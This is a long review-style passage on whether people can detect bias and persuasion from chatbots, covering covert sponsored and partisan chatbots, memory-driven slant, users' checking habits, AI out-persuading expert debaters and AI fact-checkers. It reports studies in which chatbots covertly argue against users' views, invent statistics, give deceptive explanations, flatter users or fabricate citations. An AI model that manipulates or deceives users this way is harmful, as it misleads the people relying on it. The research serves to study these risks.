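When the researchers asked afterwards whether the chatbot was biased, 54% of people who had used a partisan version said it probably or definitely was. That is more than twice the share of Salvi and colleagues' participants who noticed an unlabelled sales pitch. Party positions are familiar, so people may have recognised them more easily than a preference for a random book. The two figures aren't closely comparable, though, because a direct question about bias can suggest the idea to people, and some will guess yes.

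Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people from it. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people were influenced between those who recognised the bias and those who didn't, though they acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect one. Participants also reported the bias only after both tasks, so some may have recognised it after changing their minds. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read about the supposed bias before the conversation, when they could still use it to question what the chatbot wrote.

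Some of the influence may also have been reasonable, since a biased speaker can still make a sound argument. The researchers found that the liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. For example, the conservative chatbot wrote more about safety and security, and the liberal one more about fairness. To correct for this, participants would have had to think of what the chatbot had left out, which is harder than recognising its politics.

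Democrats who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI than most people were influenced somewhat less on the conservative topics. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers found only marginal signs of it in the budget task. They also did not vary anyone's knowledge, so other differences that go with knowing more about AI, such as education, may explain the result.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

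In the experiments by Salvi, Fisher and their colleagues, every participant had to discuss the subject on which the chatbot was biased, whereas ordinary users choose their own subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a relevant subject to come up (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

A study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third also used an unmodified version, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

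Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Hidden influence can therefore be weak, and a user who doesn't notice that a chatbot is arguing against her views can still be unlikely to change them.

The open conversation was about the policy from the start, but the covert chatbot could argue only when a user raised it. Someone who mostly wants recipes and help with emails may rarely do that. The gap therefore doesn't mean that arguments lose their force when their purpose is hidden. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations.

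The same reasoning is less reassuring about shopping. A person who asks a chatbot which book to buy has already raised the sponsor's subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. That may be why a chatbot hiding its intent could still nearly double the share of people choosing sponsored books. Voters who ask a chatbot about a candidate would be in a similar position. A covert campaign might therefore have little effect on most users but a larger effect on the few who ask about the election, and an average across all users would not show this difference.

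### Slant that nobody ordered

Sometimes a slanted answer has no hidden purpose behind it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read either Wikipedia's summaries of two historical events or factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. The events were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, which involved 65,000 workers, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

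On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of the Wikipedia summaries averaged 3.47. Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, although the researchers had asked the model only to write as a historian and teacher. The average was 3.67 when they told it to write from a liberal perspective and 3.36 when they told it to write from a conservative one. Compared with the Wikipedia summaries, the ordinary summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones.

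A difference of 0.1 on a five-point scale is small, and it shows only that GPT-4o's summaries affected readers differently from Wikipedia's. Wikipedia has its own emphasis, so it isn't a perfectly neutral standard. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a reason for caution. In its experiments, models instructed to argue for one side clearly persuaded people, but the same models had no detectable effect when they only provided information. The data were good enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

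If ordinary answers do have a small slant, checking for a motive is a poor way to find it. A reader who asks who paid for GPT-4o's account of the Seattle strike will correctly conclude that no union or employer did. She may then trust the account more than she should, because the slant comes from the model's training and not from anyone's attempt to persuade her.

Slant can also vary from one user to another. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states send the same political questions from their own accounts just before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The users sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the answers for partisan slant without being told which setting each came from.

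When ChatGPT's memory was on, its answers leaned slightly further toward the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the lean was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when researchers repeated the audit with 167 users a week after the election. The audits did not measure whether ChatGPT's answers changed anyone's vote.

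A Democrat who gets a slightly more Democratic answer is unlikely to suspect anything, since it fits what she already thinks and she never sees the answer a Republican gets. If she turned off ChatGPT's memory and asked again, she couldn't tell from a single pair of answers whether a difference came from her history or from chance, because ChatGPT's answers vary a little each time. The researchers could detect the slant only by comparing answers from many accounts.

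## Checking what is said instead of who says it

A shopper who can't tell whether a chatbot has a sponsor can still look up the annual fee of the card it recommends. Content checks like this could make up for a weak motive check if people do them and can test the important claims.

### Why Mercier thinks people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier thinks people check what they hear fairly well. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reviewed evidence from psychology and social science and concluded that people compare messages with what they already believe and adjust their trust to the source's competence and benevolence.

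In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both benefit from it on average. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop doing it. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points something out to them. Humans can safely accept far more from one another because they check what they are told.

*Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* uses the term "plausibility checking" for comparing a claim with existing beliefs. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, resisting a claim that contradicts our beliefs is sensible, because such a claim is more likely than usual to be unreliable. Trust in the speaker or a good argument can overcome this resistance. In experiments Mercier describes, most people confidently gave wrong answers to trick questions in logic and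 maths, but changed their minds quite easily when they heard the argument for the right answer.

He therefore thinks people reject accurate information, for example about vaccines, more often than they accept falsehoods. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of his 2020 book agrees that people are discerning but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

People also seem to check plausibility when the speaker is a machine. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports an experiment by Asheley Landrum and two colleagues in which 1,502 Americans read health advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised AI nurse or ChatGPT. Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. Whether the advice matched common expectations mattered about as much, with average ratings of 3.46 for advice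 that did and 3.12 for advice that didn't.

But the unexpected advice was medically accurate, and participants marked it down more when the question was about chest discomfort than when it was about eating eggs. Checking plausibility can make people doubt good advice when they need it most. It also misses falsehoods that sound likely, which are usually all a seller needs. And it doesn't reveal what a chatbot has left out. For example, a traveller could confirm every fact about a sponsored flight without learning that a cheaper one existed.

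### Knowledge, sources and time

To test a claim properly, a user needs enough background knowledge to judge it, sources she can inspect, and time. Many people ask a chatbot because they lack that knowledge. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* notes that people often can't evaluate a scientific claim themselves and may do better to ask whom to believe. A chatbot user who asks that must again judge the speaker's competence and motives. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

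People need a reason to check an argument carefully, and suspicion of the speaker can provide one. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a speaker's conclusions followed logically from his premises. They were better at spotting invalid conclusions when the speaker was a corrupt local politician than when he was a respected member of the community. When the conclusions were valid, who the speaker was made no significant difference. The experiment didn't involve chatbots, but it suggests that people may examine a chatbot's arguments less carefully if it seems to have no motive to mislead them.

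### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of checking in 489,283 real exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations date from October 2025 or earlier, and users had either shared them publicly or agreed to let researchers collect them. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these responses into three groups. Questions such as "What is your source?" and "Are you sure?" counted as checking, corrections and objections as challenging, and carrying on without doing any of these as accepting.

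Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. Much of the questioning was in a minority of conversations. Users questioned at least 70% of the answers in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with five or more such exchanges. Conversations that began with a technical problem were more likely to be in that tenth than those that began with a writing task (14.0% against 5.2%), perhaps because someone who runs faulty code soon finds out that it doesn't work.

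The logs don't record what people did outside the conversation. If a user checked an answer elsewhere, found it was right and moved on, Biswas and Lin's method would count her as accepting it. If she found it was wrong and left, the exchange wouldn't be in the data. *Just Checking* (2025) describes research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people moved between chatbots and search engines, sometimes using Google to check ChatGPT. Yazan and colleagues did record visits to other websites, and many of their participants made none.

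Some of the checks in the logs may also have achieved little. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system again, and a sycophantic chatbot may abandon a correct answer under pressure. The 28.7% figure depends on how the language model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the replies the model had labelled as checks or challenges, but nobody measured how many the model had missed.

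### Citing a source and showing it

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers containing something checkable appealed to an outside authority, such as research, reports or experts. Only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. Software identified the appeals to authority, and a small audit suggested that about a third of those it found were false alarms. Correcting for that lowers the share to about 21%, still about 16 times the share with a web address.

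Users may have seen more links than the records show. Perplexity is a chatbot that searches the web and displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contained a web address, so the records are probably missing many links. But an appeal to authority doesn't help users check a claim if it gives them no source to open.

Naming a source may make an AI's claim more convincing even when the source doesn't exist. Biswas and Lin give the example of an answer that begins "According to the agency's official notice". If a colleague said this, it would suggest she had seen the notice, but a language model can produce the phrase whether or not there is one. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted precedents that an AI system had made up.

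Even a real source may not support the claim next to it. Biswas and Lin review audits that found such citations in AI-generated answers. Experiments in their review suggest that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. Users who see a citation but don't open it could therefore become more confident without being better informed.

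In the logs, users questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. The ratio of checks to acceptances was about 1.7 times as high, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about 1.9 times as high. Web addresses may help people find mistakes, but chatbots may also include them more often when users are already sceptical.

A link can also help with the problem of motive by taking a user from a chatbot whose interests are hidden to a page whose author she can judge, such as a bank or a consumer group. But the chatbot still chooses which pages to link to, so a page she finds herself is a better test.

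### More claims than anyone can check

Checking becomes much harder when a chatbot is trying to win an argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They gave the models various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values, and found that using facts and evidence worked best. Models given this strategy moved opinions by 10.60 points out of 100, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

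An automated fact-checking system, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

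LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a London School of Economics news release, summarises this as a trade-off in which the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. However, the researchers compared models, training methods and instructions, not individual arguments, and found some evidence that the falsehoods were a by-product rather than what persuaded people. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims were also not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because one kind of training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

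The finding is still worrying for anyone who relies on content checks. If listeners had been good at spotting false claims, a chatbot that made more of them should have been less persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well chatbots and skilled humans persuaded 6,923 people in 18,978 online conversations. The researchers didn't tell these people whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers paid them to study the issues in advance and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the chatbot would have written in their place.

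| Persuader | Words per message | Time taken to reply | Persuasion compared with an unrestricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| Chatbot restricted to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted chatbot was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so the chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. The restriction reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The researchers also found that a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

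Participants were poor at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Participants had little time to check the claims. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and looking up 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour. The software also ended the conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. Someone at home could stop to look up the most important claims, so the experiment mainly shows how well people can judge a stream of claims as they read it.

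The chatbots' advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue beforehand (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). General knowledge of an issue may not be enough to recognise that a particular statistic is wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the long, rapid messages left participants less opportunity to think of counterarguments. If so, the chatbots' influence might have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the chatbots had kept at least as large a share of their effect. Participants may have thought carefully about the arguments without being able to tell which factual claims were false.

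In the 2024 interview, Mercier said he wasn't worried about AI persuasion, though he said he didn't know much about language models. He agreed with the interviewer that AI might never become much more persuasive than the most persuasive people. He expected people's limited attention to constrain persuasion on complicated questions, since hardly anyone would read even a brilliantly persuasive book.

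Chatbots have since beaten some of the world's best debaters by a clear margin, at least in writing. Mercier was thinking mainly of articles and books, but a chatbot can answer a reader's objections, and he thinks people change their minds more readily when they can exchange arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Mercier's point about attention has held up better, since a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks had little effect when it had to wait for a political subject to come up.

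Facts worked better than storytelling, which also fits his view that people respond to reasons. But a listener can find a claim plausible and relevant without knowing whether it is true.

### A second AI as the checker

A user who can't check 37 claims herself could ask another chatbot to do it. A good checker would have to notice when a speaker has something to gain and when a claim is false.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models discount what they are told by people who have something to gain. They gave ten models the stories about credit cards, houses and drugs that Oktar and colleagues had used with people. The ratings of four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 to 0.94. Smaller models did worse, and so did models that reason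 before answering. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, followed Oktar and colleagues' model fairly well when it was supposed to be receiving the advice itself (a correlation of 0.79), but not when it was helping a user who had received the advice, as a checker does (−0.14).

The researchers then used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Three models rated how good each product was, how trustworthy the channel was and how much the channel gained from the deal. If the models were discounting paid praise consistently, their product ratings should have been predictable from the other two ratings. The correlations were all below 0.2, and several were close to zero. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, eight of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.31.

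This doesn't show that the models were worse than people, because no people rated the videos. Every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives may have varied less than in the stories, which alone could lower the correlations. The models may also have considered things the Bayesian calculation leaves out, such as how much a channel knows about the product. All three models are now old. Even so, a user who wants a chatbot to consider a speaker's motives should probably tell it to. That will help less when the speaker is another chatbot, because it may not announce its sponsor as a YouTuber usually does.

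Checking the content has its own difficulties. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers who stay with a company. The models then gave their own estimates. In some versions, one source supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, which is far too small for such precision.

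When the researchers showed the models that claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the error at least 95% of the time. But the models also criticised all the valid claims, and they rarely found a subtler error in another scenario. When the claim was one of four, the impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin of error suspicious in its written reasoning but still decided to give the source significant weight.

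Telling the models to verify the statistics made some of them rely less on both impossible and valid figures. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but some of their results are more encouraging. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source of the statistics), the instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but on valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. A user would probably learn more by asking a checker about one claim at a time than by asking whether a whole conversation was reliable.

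A second chatbot also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the second wrongly flags 10% of those correct answers. If the second catches 70% of the errors, an answer that passes is 96% likely to be right. If it catches only 20% because both were trained on the same mistaken web pages, the figure is 91%, barely above the 90% without a check.

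If someone uses a second chatbot to check the first, the company that owns the second has interests too. If a bank pays the company behind both chatbots, that payment may lead the first to recommend the bank and the second to approve the recommendation.

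## Whether careful reasoners are more exposed

Maynard suspects that sophisticated users, who might be expected to check a chatbot's claims more carefully, could be more open to its influence than other people. He calls this possibility the "intelligent user trap" and presents it as speculation that nobody has tested directly. If he is right, efforts to protect "vulnerable users" overlook a group that needs help, because they usually focus on people with less education or less experience of technology.

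Psychologists separately measure several traits that "careful" could refer to. Need for cognition, measured by questionnaire, is how much a person enjoys and seeks out thinking that takes effort. Cognitive reflection is the ability to resist a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In a well-known test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Somebody can enjoy thinking without being good at it, so a finding about one of these traits may not hold for the others.

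### More use and closer use

Maynard's simplest reason for his conjecture is that sophisticated users get more of their information from chatbots. A researcher who uses one to brainstorm hypotheses, draft literature reviews and debug code reads far more of its output than someone who asks it about the weather.

A careful user who reads more chatbot answers could end up worse off even if she judges each one better. Suppose a chatbot misleads a casual user with one answer in 500 and a careful user with one in 1,000. If the careful user reads ten times as many answers, she will be misled five times as often in total. Most experiments give everyone a similar number of answers, so they can't detect this effect. Maynard admits that heavier use could also help, because practice may teach people when to doubt a chatbot.

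Part of Maynard's argument assumes that careful people use chatbots more, but it isn't clear that they do. He cites a 2025 study of 666 people by Gerlich, in which those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. Heavy use may not have caused the lower scores, since people who dislike critical thinking may be drawn to AI. But whatever the cause, the correlation is the opposite of the one he assumes.

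Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found something similar when they gave people puzzles and an optional chatbot. In their first experiment, participants with a higher need for cognition opened the chatbot less often. This may not hold for work tasks, because someone who enjoys puzzles has little reason to ask for the answer, but a lawyer with forty contracts to read may use a chatbot however much she likes thinking.

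Maynard also expects sophisticated users to work more closely with chatbots. A programmer may develop an idea with a chatbot over several hours, while a casual user asks a question and moves on. The chatbot's suggestions may come to feel like part of the programmer's own thinking, which would make her less likely to question them.

Working closely with AI can affect people's judgment. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, mention an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. Shaw and Nave cite a study of endoscopy in which doctors who had become used to AI assistance did worse without it. Neither finding shows that careful people are more affected than others, and the endoscopy study is about losing a skill, which is different from accepting a misleading claim.

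Maynard supports this point with a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people made decisions about food with an AI's help. They relied on the AI less when the software made them think before using its advice, for example by asking them to decide first. This fits his view that some distance from the AI helps people judge what it tells them. But these measures most helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. That trait seems to have been an advantage once something prompted them to think.

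### Confidence in one's own judgment

A user who feels sure she would notice a misleading answer may read less carefully than one who has doubts. Maynard adds that experts may look for the wrong kind of mistake. An experienced programmer may catch every invented function name in a chatbot's answer but miss that the answer frames the problem in a way that rules out a better solution.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. About half of its 1,192 American participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, an AI gave its verdict, and participants could revise their rating. The verdict was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also read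 the AI's explanation.

*Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (MIT Media Lab, 2025) reports that people who were confident in their own knowledge were more influenced by an AI's misleading explanations when it called false headlines true. This confidence made no significant difference when the AI called true headlines false.

Yeo and colleagues found the opposite when people read arguments on subjects such as lab-grown meat. Those who considered themselves familiar with a subject changed their opinions less. In both experiments, people rated their own knowledge without being tested, so a high rating could reflect knowledge, overconfidence or both. People who knew about lab-grown meat may also have already had firmer opinions, while hardly anyone has a firm opinion about whether a particular headline is true. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, self-rated knowledge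 made no detectable difference to the effect of warnings about political bias.

None of these researchers asked people how confident they were that they could spot a misleading AI, which is the kind of confidence Maynard has in mind. An experimenter could ask this at the start, then test whether the most confident participants checked the AI's answers less and missed more of the misleading ones.

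Even correct knowledge about a machine may not protect users from its flattery. The Transmitter notes that users in Fogg and Nass's experiment who knew the computer's praise was fake also rated their own performance higher.

### Skill at defending a belief

Maynard finds it especially intriguing that clever people may be better at finding reasons for what they already believe. He draws on research led by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. In 2012, Kahan and colleagues found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were more politically divided about the risks of climate change than those with less.

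In an experiment published in 2017, Kahan and colleagues tested a possible explanation they called "motivated numeracy". Participants saw a small table of invented results and had to work out what it showed. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Many people notice the 223 and conclude that the cream works. But 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream did more harm than good. Participants with better numeracy were more likely to get this right.

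Another version presented the numbers as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Numeracy now helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about the table than the least numerate did. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, checking the numbers more carefully when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

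Later research casts doubt on that conclusion. In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that a conservative might misread the handgun table because she already believes that such bans don't work, without any wish to defend her party. In their three studies, which accounted for participants' existing beliefs about the facts, political identity still affected how people read the data, but no more among sophisticated people than among others. Sophistication did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of those existing beliefs. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent Americans.

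Even if Kahan and colleagues were right, motivated numeracy would make clever people easier for a chatbot to influence only in some cases. Someone who is good at defending her beliefs should be harder to persuade when a chatbot argues against them. She is more at risk from a sycophantic chatbot, because it agrees with her and she can supply any reasons it leaves out. Maynard's argument also requires that a chatbot nudge her toward a new belief, which she then defends as skilfully as her old ones. That may happen, but Kahan's research didn't test it, because it concerned opinions that people already had.

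### Strong arguments and selected facts

A finding from persuasion research gives a better reason to worry about careful readers. In 1983, John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and Katherine Morris showed students either strong or weak arguments for the same proposal. Argument strength affected students with a high need for cognition more than those with a low one.

Careful reasoners should be hard to influence with bad arguments but easier with good ones. This matters because Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade people most effectively with facts and evidence. Responding to strong evidence is usually a virtue, but it can mislead a reader when someone else chooses the evidence.

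Suppose ten facts bear on whether a policy is good, five in favour and five against, and each is strong enough to double or halve the odds. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the policy is good and considers all ten will end at 50%, because the facts cancel out. A campaign's chatbot mentions only the five favourable facts to three readers who also start at 50%.

| Reader | Odds that the policy is good | Probability |
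|---|---|---|
| Gives each fact its full weight | 32 to 1 | 0.97 |
| Gives each fact half its weight | 5.7 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Knows that the chatbot chose only favourable facts | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

A reader who gives each fact its full weight doubles the odds five times. A reader who gives each fact half its weight, perhaps because he is skimming, multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 each time, so the less careful reader ends up closer to the 50% that all ten facts would support.

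Fact-checking doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the chatbot adds two false claims, each of which would also double the odds if it were true. About 29% of its claims are now false, close to the share for the most persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The careful reader catches and ignores both false claims, so she stays at 0.97. The skimmer misses them, but he gives all seven claims half their weight and reaches 0.92, which is still closer to 0.5.

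The skimmer is only lucky, though. If the five favourable facts had been the only relevant ones, 0.97 would have been right and his 0.85 too low. His inattention makes him respond less to all evidence, misleading or not.

Only the reader who stays at 0.5 makes a motive check, since she allows for how the chatbot chose its facts. A person can be very good at following arguments without thinking to do this. If the chatbot seems to have no stake in the policy, even a careful reader may see no reason to wonder what it left out.

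### Catching wrong answers

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it in three experiments, in which a total of 1,372 people tried to answer seven trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Most participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

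In the first experiment, people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with one answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, although they consulted it on only about half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

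Careful people's accuracy suffered a little less when the chatbot was wrong. Across the three experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's estimates imply that this ratio would be roughly 13 for someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, and 11 for someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence. It would be about 45 for someone one standard deviation above average in trust in AI, so trust mattered much more than carefulness.

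The separate experiments were less consistent. In the first, people with a high need for cognition consulted the chatbot less often, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. In the second, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the chatbot after consulting it. When the researchers combined all three experiments, both traits predicted rejecting a wrong answer and then finding the right one. Some of the protection may still have come from not consulting the chatbot at all, which wouldn't help someone whose job requires using one.

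The experiments also can't show how much scrutiny people gave the answers. Shaw and Nave counted every case where someone consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer as surrender. A participant who studied its explanation and found it convincing would therefore count the same as one who copied the answer without reading it. Similarly, people with high fluid intelligence may have rejected wrong answers because they could solve the puzzles, without being any more suspicious of the chatbot.

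People can also become more careful when they have a reason to. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without the payments and feedback. These participants received both together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Even with both, people who consulted the chatbot followed most of its wrong answers.

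In a study by Danry and colleagues, people who scored higher on a three-question test of cognitive reflection were not significantly less affected by an AI's wrong verdicts on headlines, whether or not the AI added a misleading explanation. A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and a misleading explanation raised it by another 0.3.

The difference between the two tasks may explain this. A careful person can work out that the chatbot is wrong about a puzzle because the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, whereas checking a headline takes outside knowledge. For example, the AI defended a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had supposedly announced. A participant who knew nothing about the tour could only judge whether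 the explanation made sense.

Participants seem to have considered whether the AI's explanations logically supported its verdicts. When it wrongly called a headline true, they were less convinced by explanations that didn't. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise faulty logic, which could help with such explanations but wouldn't help people spot false ones whose logic is sound.

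The experiment may also have misclassified some well-informed people. Danry and colleagues' illustration of the trivia task lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and treats the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so a participant who accepted the explanation would have been right. The error may be only in the illustration, and the results for headlines don't depend on it.

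### Resisting a one-sided case

Yeo and colleagues tested longer arguments on 602 participants. Each person read ten arguments of 250 to 300 words written by Claude Sonnet 4, half supporting their initial opinion and half opposing it. The arguments covered subjects on which many people had no strong opinion, such as self-driving cars and the colonisation of Mars. Most participants read arguments that used a deceptive technique, such as inventing statistics, misquoting authorities or appealing to emotion. A control group read arguments that relied only on facts.

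People with lower cognitive reflection shifted their opinions more toward the position being argued for. They were especially susceptible to slanted framing and to arguments that changed the subject, for example by attacking opponents. A text can be slanted without making any false claims, so this result suggests that careful readers are better at resisting some one-sided arguments as well as some false ones.

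That doesn't contradict the example of the ten facts, because slanted framing isn't strong evidence. One of the arguments called anti-ageing treatments "a beacon of hope for all humanity". A careful reader can see that this gives her no reason to think the treatments work. The 1983 experiment also suggests that careful readers should discount weak arguments like this one. The five facts in the example are harder to resist because each of them supports the policy.

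A set of true facts that leaves out the other side would match the example more closely. Yeo and colleagues included this technique, but they put it in the same category as inventing facts. Arguments in that category persuaded people in 69.7% of cases when the argument opposed the reader's initial opinion. Because the two techniques were grouped together, we can't tell from this category whether careful readers are better at resisting selected facts, invented ones or both.

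The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. These readers often accepted an argument because its overall story was coherent, even when they distrusted some of the details. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but their responses suggest that someone can doubt a statistic and still accept the conclusion it was meant to support.

A study of longer-term use suggests that people who enjoy thinking may be more open to chatbots. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths in all four conversations. After each one, they rated how strongly they held their original position and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

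Participants with a higher need for cognition reported more change. So did those who were more agreeable or extraverted. Trust in language models had the strongest effect. But most people who began with strong convictions still had them after the last conversation. Carrillo and colleagues therefore interpret the reported changes mainly as a feeling of having been influenced, which may not reflect a lasting change of belief.

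People who enjoy thinking may also be better at noticing small changes in their opinions, or more willing to admit them. The researchers didn't measure whether people's opinions became more accurate, so some of the changes may have been improvements. The title's claim that chatbots can persuade "only" susceptible people is too strong, because the study shows who reported more change but doesn't show that everyone else was immune.

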